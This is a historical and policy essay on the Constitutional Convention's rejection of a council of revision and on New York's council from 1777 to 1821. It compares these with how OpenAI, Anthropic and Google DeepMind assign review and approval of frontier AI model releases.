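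Hamilton gave two reasons for keeping judges off the council. Judges who had already given an opinion on a bill might have an "improper bias" when they later interpreted the law. Judges who worked closely with the executive might also "embark too far" in his political views, and the two departments might gradually form a dangerous combination. Hamilton thought judges could hardly be kept too far from tasks other than expounding the law, and he was especially afraid of letting the executive corrupt or influence them.

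Hamilton's second reason is Gerry's objection to an alliance between the judges and the executive, with the executive as the stronger partner. He does not mention Gorham's fear that the judges would overpower the executive, or Martin's objection that they would have a double negative. His phrase "may be imagined" is also cautious for a former delegate. He was away from Philadelphia during the July debate, so he could not have heard most of the speeches, and he was writing to persuade voters who might reasonably have asked what was wrong with their own council. His essay is good evidence of which reasons he found presentable in March 1788, but weaker evidence of why eight delegations had voted no the previous August.

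Hamilton used the bias argument again two months later to explain why the highest court should not be part of the legislature. In *Federalist 81* (1788) he doubted that people who had broken the constitution as legislators would be "disposed to repair the breach, in the character of judges". The same objection applied to New York's high court, where senators held a majority. Hamilton evidently thought the argument applied to anyone who judged a law after helping to pass it, not only to judges on a council.

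### Why the council lost

The convention's records do not show which reasons led delegates to vote as they did. Dougherty and Heckelman (2016), in *Delegate Positions on All Substantive Roll Calls at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787*, had to infer even individual positions from speeches, motions, seconds and the rule that each delegation's majority decided its vote. They recovered 5,121 positions for 55 delegates on 620 motions, about 15 per cent of the 34,100 there would have been with full attendance. Maggs, in *A Concise Guide to the Records of the Federal Constitutional Convention*, considers six common grounds for challenging claims about the Constitution's original meaning that rely on these records, and finds some merit in all of them.

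More delegates raised bias than any other objection. King, Strong, Gorham, Rutledge and Pinckney all raised it in some form. The first three came from Massachusetts and the other two from South Carolina, and both states voted against the judges every time, so bias is a plausible reason for their votes. But New Jersey, Georgia, North Carolina and New Hampshire were just as necessary to the result, and Madison's notes contain no speech about bias from an opponent in those states.

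The delegates' experience with vetoes in their own states may also have mattered. All four Massachusetts delegates spoke against including judges, and Strong had helped draft the state constitution that gave the governor a veto without them. New York, the only state with a council of revision, voted to include judges on 6 June, its only vote on the question. But this pattern rests on two states, and South Carolina opposed including judges as firmly as Massachusetts did, though it had no veto at the time.

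Brogdon argues that the convention's rejection of the council "rested significantly on the stated assumption" that courts would refuse to apply unconstitutional laws. Gerry and Martin did give that as a reason to leave judges out, and Wilson and Mason granted that courts would have this power. Brogdon is answering the legal historian Larry Kramer, who called the exchange inconclusive because the delegates were discussing how to get better laws rather than how to stop unconstitutional ones. Kramer is right that Wilson and Mason mainly wanted better laws. But Gerry used the courts' power as an argument against the council on 4 June, and Madison recorded no objection to the power itself until Mercer's in August.

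Even so, a delegate could expect judicial review and still want the council, as Wilson and Mason did. Dickinson opposed the council in June and by August thought that courts should have no power to set laws aside, so his opposition probably did not depend on expecting judicial review. Brown's *The Constitution Before the Court* examines how far American political thinkers of the period opposed judicial review as unrepublican, and treats Madison's revisionary power as a different way of guarding a constitution. Mercer and Dickinson would have recognised a choice between the two, though most of the delegates who spoke about the council did not present them as alternatives.

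*Learning from the Great Council of Revision Debate* (2006), in the Review of Politics, argues that both sides thought judges should not make policy from the bench, though they disagreed about whether judges should help to make it on a council. Barry (1989), in *The Council of Revision and the Limits of Judicial Power*, had already linked the council with the limits on what judges may do. The speeches support the 2006 reading, because Wilson and Mason wanted judges on the council so that they could object to laws they would have to enforce in court. Brogdon reaches a similar conclusion, and points out that a paper Randolph submitted on 10 July would have let national judges void state laws contrary to "equity and justice". Randolph evidently thought they would need express permission to do that.

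Both sides held this belief, though, so it cannot by itself explain why one side lost the vote. It does help to show that the delegates were choosing whether to give judges an additional political power.

The next vote on 15 August is better evidence. As soon as Madison's motion and a proposal to postpone the subject had failed, Williamson moved to raise the majority needed to override the president from two thirds to three quarters. He said he would rather trust the president alone with the veto than let judges into "the business of legislation". The change passed by six states to four, with Pennsylvania divided. Connecticut, North Carolina and South Carolina, which had just refused to bring in the judges, all voted for it. Because these three states were willing to strengthen the veto, fear of a strong veto probably does not explain their refusal. The convention went back to two thirds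 on 12 September but did not reconsider including the judges.

The most likely explanation combines several of the reasons delegates gave. Many wanted a check on the legislature but could provide one without judges, and they expected courts to deal with unconstitutional laws later. Leaving judges out therefore seemed to sacrifice little, so a delegate could reject the council without believing that prior involvement would bias judges very much. This account fits the speeches and the August votes, but it remains a guess for the states whose delegates said little.

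The convention's choice may have had a drawback. The political scientist Michael Zuckert, whose 2009 study Brogdon discusses, concluded that the convention left courts with political tasks and only legal tools for performing them. Brogdon thinks the tension is manageable if courts keep to real disputes between parties with something at stake, which keeps them from becoming an unauthorised council of revision.

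Harrison (2026), in *The Power of Congress to Make the Supreme Court More Like a Council…*, compares the present system with a model council that has an absolute veto and settles constitutional questions for good before a bill takes effect. This council is narrower than the one Wilson wanted because it could not object to a bill for being merely foolish, and stronger because the legislature could not override it. A law that passed the council would bind everyone at once, and nobody could later challenge it on grounds the council had already considered. Under the Constitution, an unconstitutional law is invalid from the day it is enacted, even if no court says so for years, so someone who breaks it in the meantime has committed no crime.

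That is a considerable benefit of waiting, but it depends on somebody being able to sue. In 1923 the Supreme Court turned away a taxpayer who wanted to stop a federal spending programme, because stopping it would not necessarily have lowered her taxes. In *United States v. Butler* (1936) it found a farm programme unconstitutional, in a case brought by someone who owed a tax earmarked to pay for it. Harrison writes that many other New Deal programmes probably conflicted with that ruling, but Congress paid for them from general revenue, so nobody had standing to challenge them. Gerry had assured the convention that judges would have a sufficient check through their power to expound the laws, but he was speaking of encroachments on their own department, where a judge may well get the chance to rule. A court may never get a case about the "largesses to the people" that worried Morris.

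## Who sits on frontier AI release panels, and who decides

OpenAI's chief executive receives advice from a safety panel before releasing a powerful model, but can ignore it. Gouverneur Morris proposed a similar arrangement for the president in August 1787, with a Council of State whose opinions would not be binding. Anthropic gives its safety officer a share in the decision, which is closer to New York's Council of Revision. Google DeepMind leaves approval to an internal forum. How much of the 1787 dispute applies to these companies depends largely on who chooses the reviewers and whether they later have to judge the same model.

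### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" for models that would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and "Critical" for models that would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and before it continues developing a Critical one.

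OpenAI staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper testing, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

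The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The same person appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and appoints its chair, who settles the group's position when it needs a final decision. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A reviewer who keeps objecting therefore cannot block a release and may not be reappointed when the term ends.

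OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Much of the work on Astra was still on hold, while some continued under stricter security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

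By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. Later that month it held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026, with Astra possibly over the threshold, it was still promising a revision. So it was working out the safeguards for Critical models while already deciding what to do with a model that might be one. New York's judges also had a vague standard, but they were not writing the constitution while they applied it.

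The group also depends on the people who do the testing. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the other members were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company whose safety practices they were reviewing. The committee's membership was the closest OpenAI has come to a council of revision, because the chief executive sat with the experts, but the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

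That September OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman or the department heads. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Management briefs them on the safety tests before a major release. Together with the full board, they can delay the release until the company addresses their concerns. The board can also reverse a decision by the chief executive and order a different one.

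In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the committee's position when they set conditions for letting OpenAI restructure its business. They required the committee to stay under the nonprofit that controls the business and to have the power to halt a release even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair could not sit on the board of the business. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, accordingly places the committee under the board of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

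### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on what the company may develop or release. Anthropic's experts first draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other staff criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too. The chief executive and the officer also decide whether the assessment is good enough. The procedure has no rule for a disagreement between them, so it is unclear whether the officer could block a release that the chief executive wanted.

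Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months instead of with each release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Risk Reports go further than system cards, which usually accompany a new model, because they include the company's reasons for going ahead.

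Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. Anthropic created the Trust to bring people without a financial stake into its governance. A 2023 post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, quotes the company's description of the Trust as an independent body of five trustees who would elect a majority of the board within four years. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

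Both the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if a major part of the decision to go ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that a release adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to sell its model, so it makes sense to require approval from people with less to gain. Either body can stop the report by withholding approval, which looks a little like Madison's August design, except that no legislature can override an objection.

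### Google DeepMind's forum

In its annual report on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". A separate council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on long-term opportunities and risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before broad release.

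A forum that approves releases has more formal power than a group that recommends them. But that power means little if the people who want a release can choose or replace the approvers, and Google's description of the forum does not make clear whether they can. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes other changes in the April 2026 version but calls its new governance section "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

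OpenAI and Anthropic give enough detail for a closer comparison:

| Reviewers | Who chooses them | What they can do | Who can overrule them | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: leaders from across the company | The chief executive or a delegate, for one year at a time | Recommend | The chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI's reasons for major releases, partly redacted |
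| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: directors outside management | The board | Delay or halt a release | Nobody in management | The framework requires none from the committee |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer is a designated employee | Decide | The board or the Trust, where marginal risk plays a major part | Risk Reports, partly redacted |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic planned for the Trust to elect most directors | Approve where marginal risk plays a major part, and otherwise receive the decision | Nobody in management | The same Risk Reports |

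### Where the comparison with the council breaks down

New York's council examined bills that others had written, but at OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive who decides on a release also runs the company that built the model and expects to earn money from it. Gerry thought a veto existed to protect the executive against the legislature, a purpose that release panels don't have. Mason's broader purpose, stopping bad measures of any kind, fits these panels better, but the chief executive who makes the final decision usually wants to release the model.

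Madison and Wilson wanted judges on the council partly to give the executive the courage to veto bills. New York's judges could do this because they held office during good behaviour until sixty, and the governor could not remove them for voting against him. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of its advisory group for one-year terms. They could still strengthen the resolve of a chief executive who already had doubts about a model, but they are badly placed to restrain one who had none. The board committee is better protected, though it depends on management's briefings for much of its information.

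A lawyer on a release panel also differs from a judge in having the company as a client, to whom the lawyer owes loyalty and confidentiality. The lawyer's warning about lawsuits may well stop a dangerous release, but the lawyer gives it to protect the company. A judge is supposed to be neutral between the company and anyone it might hurt. The lawyer's advice normally stays secret, whereas the council's objections went into the legislature's minutes.

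Companies have no equivalent of the legislature's two-thirds override. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advisory group's objection without anyone else's vote, so the objection is weaker than a qualified negative. Only the board can reverse the chief executive's refusal to release a model, so that refusal is close to an absolute negative. Inaction let a bill become law in New York, but it leaves a model unreleased.

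The council's judges could object to a law because it was unwise. OpenAI's advisory group looks only for three kinds of severe harm, so a model could pass its review and still give bad medical advice or help spread political lies. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and investigations. This narrower scope makes the group more like the council limited to constitutional points that Madison described in 1817. But OpenAI can rewrite the rules the group applies. The group advises on each change, and the chief executive normally decides.

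Gorham's complaint that judges had no particular knowledge of policy hardly applies to people who test AI models for a living. Unlike the council, they can also recommend changes, such as stronger filters or fewer users, instead of rejecting the whole proposal. This gives them much of the drafting role that Madison wanted for judges.

A release is also easier to undo than a statute, at least in part. Unless the company has published the weights, it can withdraw the model or add safeguards overnight, though it cannot reverse a cyberattack that has already happened. A dangerous model may also do damage inside the company before anyone proposes to release it. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The easier a model is to withdraw, the more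 important the later decision whether to withdraw it becomes, and a reviewer's earlier approval of the release could bias that decision.

### Reviewers who meet the same model again

Release decisions most resemble the council's when someone who helped approve a model must later decide whether the approval was right. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, and handles reports of violations. Suppose the officer approves a model in March after concluding that the policy did not require a particular safeguard, and in October an employee reports that the policy did require it. The officer must then reconsider both the release and the interpretation behind it, much as a New York judge might have had to reconsider a bill he had let pass.

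Anthropic has partly provided for this. Employees can send the report to someone else, including an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. The board also gets quarterly updates on all such reports. These protections are weakest for honest mistakes. An employee who thinks a safeguard was missing may see no misconduct to complain of, and could send the report to the officer without realising that the officer's own judgement is at issue.

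If Anthropic has started using a powerful model internally since its last Risk Report, the next report must also discuss whether that decision still appears "reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". The chief executive and the officer approve this report too, so they may be giving final approval to a review of their own decisions. An outside firm checks the company's compliance about once a year, but it reviews procedure, not whether the decisions were right.

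At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends releases and also oversees whether the company follows the framework. The company must write down why it accepts a model's remaining risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. This precaution is useful, but only for problems that someone foresees. A reviewer who wrote before a release that a certain kind of misuse would undermine the approval will find it harder to explain that misuse away afterwards.

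OpenAI's written approvals may commit reviewers to their decisions more strongly than approvals by New York's council did. The council had to give reasons only when it objected, so a judge who let a bill pass might have nothing on record to defend. OpenAI publishes its reasons for going ahead with major releases, which lets outsiders check the reasoning but also gives the reviewers who recommended the release a public argument to defend.

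Madison's best answer to the objection about bias was that a judge would seldom hear a case about an ambiguous law that he had reviewed. That answer is weaker for AI release panels. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one model to the next, and a new release needs no full review if an existing Safeguards Report already covers its risks. When that is unclear, the advisory group decides whether the framework applies. If a report from March contained a mistake, the group might rely on it again in May and July, each time with more reason to hope it was correct. AI companies also release new models far more often than a court hears a constitutional challenge to a particular statute.

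OpenAI's board committee no longer includes the chief executive, and its members are independent of management. They are still tied to their own earlier decisions, because the committee can delay a model's release and then receives monitoring reports after it. Anthropic's board and Trust are freer to judge a release in ordinary cases, since they have only been told about the decision. They lose some of that freedom in marginal-risk cases, where they have to approve it.

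This matters less for an injured person than it would have in New York, because someone harmed by an AI model can sue in a court where no panel member sits, and a regulator may also investigate. The company's review settles only what the company will do. But the company is usually the first to know that something has gone wrong, and only it can withdraw the model at once. If a reviewer is slow to admit a mistake, many more people could be hurt before a court hears the case.

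### Mixed panels and separate reviewers

OpenAI justifies its advisory group by the mix of people on it. In its February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) called the group "cross-functional" and gave its purpose as "structured oversight and decision making". According to the framework, the group brings "a diversity of perspectives" to the evidence, and reappointing some members preserves "continuity of knowledge and experience". This is close to Ellsworth's case for drawing on the judges' knowledge of law. For example, an engineer may know that a filter fails in long conversations, and a lawyer may know that the company has promised a regulator that it works, but neither sees the whole problem if they never meet.

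The criteria for outside reviewers in Anthropic's policy support separation. Reviewers should have incentives "making them likely to be candid", and their success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. The company thinks that in the longer term, third parties should probably govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, since developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

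Anthropic admits that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of outside review, and calls its own attempt an experiment. In 1788, Madison wanted separate judges for Virginia's court of appeals, whatever they cost. Virginia had other lawyers it could appoint, but very few people understand how tests of a frontier model can mislead, and many of them work for the AI companies or hold shares in them.

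Some of those closest to the work want both kinds of reviewer. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's advisory group, its board committee and its Mission Advisory Council. The dispute was partly about their contacts with outside organisations, which they say were within the scope of their jobs. They argue that safety researchers inside a company "see risks before anyone else" but rely on outside experts to work out what to do about them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and to let its own staff raise concerns without fear.

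OpenAI began a version of this in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company, under rules that include disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules can limit an assessor's ties to OpenAI, but they do less about its stake in its own earlier findings, such as a judgement that a safeguard was adequate, if that safeguard later fails.

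## How New York's council worked in practice, 1777 to 1821

Supporters of a national council expected judges to stop bad laws before they took effect, while opponents expected the work to draw judges into party politics. New York's council left evidence on both points. It had to put its objections in writing throughout its 44 years, and when the state abolished it in 1821, several people who had served on it argued publicly about what it had done.

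### How often the council objected

Most of the figures come from Jonas Platt, a justice of the state supreme court and therefore a member of the council. He was also a delegate to the 1821 convention, where he presented a year-by-year table he had compiled from the council's minutes. Carter, Stone and Gould printed it with the debates in *Reports Assembled for the Purpose of Amending the Constitution*. By Platt's count, the legislature had passed 6,590 bills, the council had objected to 128, and 17 of those had become law anyway.

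The council objected to about 1.9 per cent of bills, and the legislature overrode about 13 per cent of the objections. The council stopped 111 bills, or 1.7 per cent of the total. In an average year it read 150 bills and sent back three.

Other counts differ slightly. Peter Livingston of Dutchess County, who led the attack on the council, spoke of 124 objections, though he was answering Platt and may have misremembered. Platt's table has 83 objections on constitutional grounds and 45 on policy alone, a total of 128, but in his speech he gave 81 and 44, a total of 125. Either way, 35 per cent rested on policy alone. The 6,590 may or may not include the bills that the council stopped. If it covers only those that became law, the legislature passed 6,701, and the rate of objection is still 1.9 per cent.

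A larger uncertainty is how many bills the council got changed without formally objecting to them. Peter Sharpe, who had sat in the legislature for six of the previous seven years, had seen council members come down from their chamber and advise legislators to alter a bill so that the council would not have to send it back, and the legislators did so. Erastus Root of Delaware County, who was hostile to the council, complained of "informal amendments of midnight". None of these bills is among the 128 the council formally objected to.

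The objections were also spread unevenly over time. Platt's table shows 47 from 1778 to 1785, including 16 in 1785 alone. The delegates who discussed New York's example at Philadelphia in 1787 were therefore looking at the council in its busiest period.

Gouverneur Morris and Alexander Hamilton thought the council's veto had been too weak. According to Madison's notes for 12 September 1787, Morris, who had helped draft New York's constitution, said the state's experience showed that requiring two thirds to override a veto was insufficient. Hamilton added that the rule had failed in New York whenever the bill was popular or a faction in the legislature backed it. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with Platt's table. The council had made about fifty objections by then, so even if all 17 overrides had already happened, roughly two thirds of its objections had held. Morris and Hamilton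 may still have been right about the most important bills, since a legislature will often drop a minor bill without a fight. Both men were arguing that day for a three-quarters rule. Hamilton praised the council in Federalist 73 six months later, when he wanted New Yorkers to accept two thirds.

### What the totals can and cannot prove

Platt and Abraham Van Vechten of Albany, who also defended the council, took the low number of overrides as evidence that the legislature had usually recognised the council's wisdom. Sharpe's recollections partly support them. He had seen members hear the objections and "stand astonished" that they had voted for something plainly unconstitutional.

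Root pointed out that Platt had not said how many bills failed only because their supporters could not reach two thirds. The 111 include bills the legislature dropped because the council's objections persuaded it, and bills most members still wanted but could not pass over the council's objections. Nobody at the convention said how many there were of each. Root thought the legislature's readiness to correct its mistakes showed that a simple majority would be enough to override.

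Daniel Tompkins, the convention's president and the sitting Vice President of the United States, had served on the council for three years as a judge and ten as governor. He used Platt's statistics to argue that the council had been hastier than the legislature. The legislature had rejected 13 per cent of the council's objections, while the council had objected to fewer than 2 per cent of the legislature's bills. This comparison assumes that the council was wrong whenever the legislature overrode it, and that every bill the council let pass was sound. Several delegates had examples of bills it should have stopped.

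Platt also claimed that in "a thousand instances" the council had deterred bad bills without having to use its power, as Mason had expected a national council to do. Platt had an obvious interest in believing this, but Martin Van Buren, the future president, who wanted to abolish the council, agreed that the silent effect of the veto was "doubtless greater" than the effect of using it. Van Buren was defending a veto in general, though, and expected a governor's veto to have the same effect.

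### Objections to law and objections to policy

Livingston accused the council of his day of usurping a power to judge whether bills were wise. He said that John Jay, as governor, had held that the council should pass any constitutional bill. Tompkins also thought the framers had meant to limit the council to constitutional questions, and said that members of the 1777 convention had told him so.

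The council's minutes show that it objected to bills on policy grounds. Platt found that it unanimously returned the first bill it considered solely because it judged the bill to be against the public good. Jay, then chief justice, drafted the objections. In 1779 the council objected on policy grounds to a bill against horse racing. In 1785 it rejected a ban on smallpox inoculation because it thought the state should encourage the practice, and in 1788 it stopped the sale of Governor's Island in New York harbour because the state might need the island for defence. In 1798, when Jay was governor, the council objected, with his agreement, to letting officials keep certain public records on paper instead of parchment.

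Platt explained why this power had mattered so much in New York. He estimated that private acts made up three quarters of the statute book. These acts gave rights to particular people or companies, and once one took effect, no later legislature could take the rights away, however foolish the grant.

The council examined a grant of this kind in 1785, when it considered a bill to incorporate the tradesmen and mechanics of New York City. Street's *The Council of Revision of the State of New York* reprints the objections of 8 March, written by Justice John Sloss Hobart. The first was that the bill was unnecessary if its purpose was charity, since many charitable societies managed without incorporation. Hobart argued that only something unusual in the applicants' situation, which ordinary relief could not meet, would justify it. It is sensible to ask whether a special favour is needed, but a judge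 is not particularly qualified to answer.

In the same month the council rejected a bill for the gradual abolition of slavery because it would have denied Black New Yorkers the vote. The legislature failed to override the objection, and the state had no gradual abolition law until 1799. The council had found a serious injustice in the bill, but it could only accept or reject the whole, so the provisions that would have freed people were lost too.

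Many objections combined law with policy, so Platt's division is less tidy than it looks. One example is the message of 9 October 1780 against a council of safety, which Alvis and Postell reprint. George Clinton, Chief Justice Richard Morris and Hobart were present, the smallest number that could act. They objected to the delegation of legislative power and said the new body would control the governor, in whom the constitution had vested the executive power. They also said it would "embarrass government and destroy its present energy", which is a judgement about how to run a state in wartime. The legislature did not override their objections.

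This veto served both Gerry's purpose of protecting the executive and Mason's of stopping bad laws. It also protected the presiding governor's independence.

### The bills it let through

James Hogeboom of Rensselaer County told the convention that the council had been "weighed in the balance, and found wanting". He complained that it had objected too little. He said it had let the legislature sell the state's public lands for a trifle, when careful management could have paid for schools permanently. It had passed an insolvency law that helped dishonest debtors escape their creditors, and it had approved lotteries and one bank after another until the state's currency was ruined. He blamed the legislature more than the judges, whose integrity he did not question.

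These are the kind of laws that Gouverneur Morris wanted a council to stop. The insolvency law resembles the case of the lender repaid in worthless paper. New York's judges had the power that Wilson and Mason wanted for national judges, but by Hogeboom's account they often did not use it.

The most damaging example was a bank charter of 1812. Van Buren and Root both said that corruption had helped it through the legislature, and Governor Tompkins had suspended the session to delay it. When the bill reached the council, a majority let it pass. According to Van Buren, they said that it contained nothing unconstitutional and that the legislature was the judge of whether it was expedient. But the council had objected to paper records on policy grounds, so declining to judge a large bank on the same grounds was inconsistent.

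Sharpe told a worse story, from a year when the governor had warned against new banks. Two bills for country banks were waiting in the council when the house rejected a bill for the Franklin Bank in New York City. The night before the legislature was due to adjourn, a rumour spread that no bank bill would get through unless the Franklin Bank's did. The house recalled the bill, broke its own rules to reverse its vote, and passed it. The country bank bills then came back from the council. Sharpe did not say who had started the rumour or whether it was true, but the legislators plainly believed that council members might bargain over a veto.

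Some failures came from a lack of time. Kent, who had sat on the council for 23 years and was chancellor by 1821, said that it sometimes had to examine a third of a session's laws on the last day. Its members divided the bills among themselves. In 1820 the council approved a bill to incorporate the village of Canandaigua. When a representative took it home, the people who had asked for it found that it provided for impounding the village trustees instead of their hogs. Madison had expected judges to improve the drafting of laws, and no doubt they often did when they had time to read them.

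Bills still before the council when the legislature adjourned could be delayed too long. Sharpe had seen useful laws wait a year and then come back without objection.

### Judges and parties

Tompkins said that for thirty years the council had divided by party whenever the two houses did. He admitted that he had probably mixed politics into his own votes without realizing it. He blamed the arrangement more than the judges. He said he had never known a more upright body than the supreme court when it was hearing cases, or one "more devoted and firm in party" when it was reviewing bills.

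His first example was a bill of March 1809 to change the state's four senate districts. Some years earlier, by his account, the council had let the party then in power hold a census early, reasoning that the constitution required one every seven years but did not forbid more. The legislature had also redrawn districts between censuses without objection. In 1809 a change threatened the party that most of the council supported, and the council found that the legislature could redraw the districts only immediately after a census.

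Kent answered from the council's minutes. In 1809, four judges had voted for the objections, and the governor and two judges had voted against them. The four were evenly split between two parties, so Kent concluded that party had not decided the vote. Tompkins replied that the state had three parties at the time, that two of them were allied against the third, and that the vote had followed the alliance. He said the council had divided the same way over bank charters and every other political question.

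Kent had shown that the majority did not come from one party, but he needed to show more than that. If Tompkins was right about the alliance, the minutes fit his account as well as they fit Kent's. Chief Justice Ambrose Spencer, who had been on the losing side in 1809, denied that party feeling could affect most of the council's business, and said that Tompkins could confess for himself but not for Spencer.

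The second example was a November 1812 bill to pay two additional supreme court judges. The council objected that English common-law courts had never had more than five judges each, and that New York had inherited this maximum. Tompkins called the reasoning absurd and said that even in England the number depended on the executive. All four judges present supported all five objections, while Tompkins voted against only the first. Kent took the judges' agreement as more evidence of their independence from party.

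But the judges had another interest in the bill, because two new judges would have added two votes to the council. Tompkins said that politicians had pressed for the new judges for party purposes, and that he had suspended the legislature partly to prevent the appointments. The power to review bills had given politicians a reason to enlarge the court. It also meant that the sitting judges were deciding how many colleagues could outvote them.

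Kent's figures for both votes include the governor's vote, although the judges were not tied either time. The governor therefore did not always save his vote for breaking ties.

The War of 1812 did the council more harm than either of these disputes. For part of the war, one house of the legislature tried to fund the state's defence while the other prepared to impeach the governor for spending money without authority. Voters then elected a legislature that would pay for the war. Van Buren recalled that the council objected to several of the new legislature's acts, and that people circulated the objections around the state to stir up opposition. He thought this turned the public against the council.

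One of the bills, in September 1814, would have helped to catch deserters from the United States army and navy. The council objected that the bill infringed personal rights. Root was indignant, because deserters were walking around openly and local jailers would not hold them. He added that the council had never minded a much older law that allowed anyone travelling on a Sunday to be arrested without a warrant.

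Root's comparison is a fair criticism of the council's consistency, but a wartime law for seizing suspected deserters is the kind of popular measure that an independent council exists to examine. Martin had warned in 1787 that judges who opposed such measures would lose the people's confidence. New York's judges lost it, though they may have been doing their duty in 1814.

### The veto of 20 November 1820

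By 1820 many New Yorkers wanted to revise the constitution, mainly because of a separate body, the Council of Appointment, which gave out state offices. In January an Assembly committee also listed the Council of Revision as a subject for a convention. *The Second Constitution, 1821*, a chapter in a history of the state's constitutions, reprints the committee's report. The committee said it knew of no case in which the council's veto had caused "any very serious evil", but it worried about a future conflict between the council and the other branches that voters would have no way to settle.

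Governor DeWitt Clinton, George Clinton's nephew, asked the legislature on 7 November 1820 to arrange a convention. He suggested that the legislature either call a convention with general powers or first ask voters whether they wanted one. Either way, he said, voters should have to approve the result.

The legislature took the first course. On 10 November, Michael Ulshoeffer introduced a bill for a convention that could alter any part of the constitution and would then submit the whole to the voters. The legislature passed it on 20 November, and the council rejected it the same day. Kent and Spencer voted to object, and Justices Joseph Yates and John Woodworth voted to let the bill pass. Clinton broke the tie by voting to object, although the bill followed one of his two suggestions.

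Kent wrote the objections. He argued that the constitution was the will of the people and that only the people could change it. Voters had chosen the legislature to make laws under the constitution, so he doubted that it could start a process for replacing the constitution without asking them. The state had held one earlier convention, in 1801, without a prior vote, but it had only two specific questions to settle. Kent's second objection was that voters would have to accept or reject all the changes together, even if they liked some and disliked others.

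Some people answered that the bill only recommended a convention and compelled nobody. Spencer replied at the 1821 convention that the bill gave voters no way to reject a convention, even if ninety-nine in a hundred opposed it, and that ten votes in a county would have been enough to elect its delegates.

These were respectable constitutional arguments, but the people making them risked losing their power. The convention could have abolished the council, and an Assembly committee had already proposed that it consider doing so. No rule required a member to step aside from a bill that threatened his own power, and stepping aside would have been difficult anyway because the bill threatened all the members equally.

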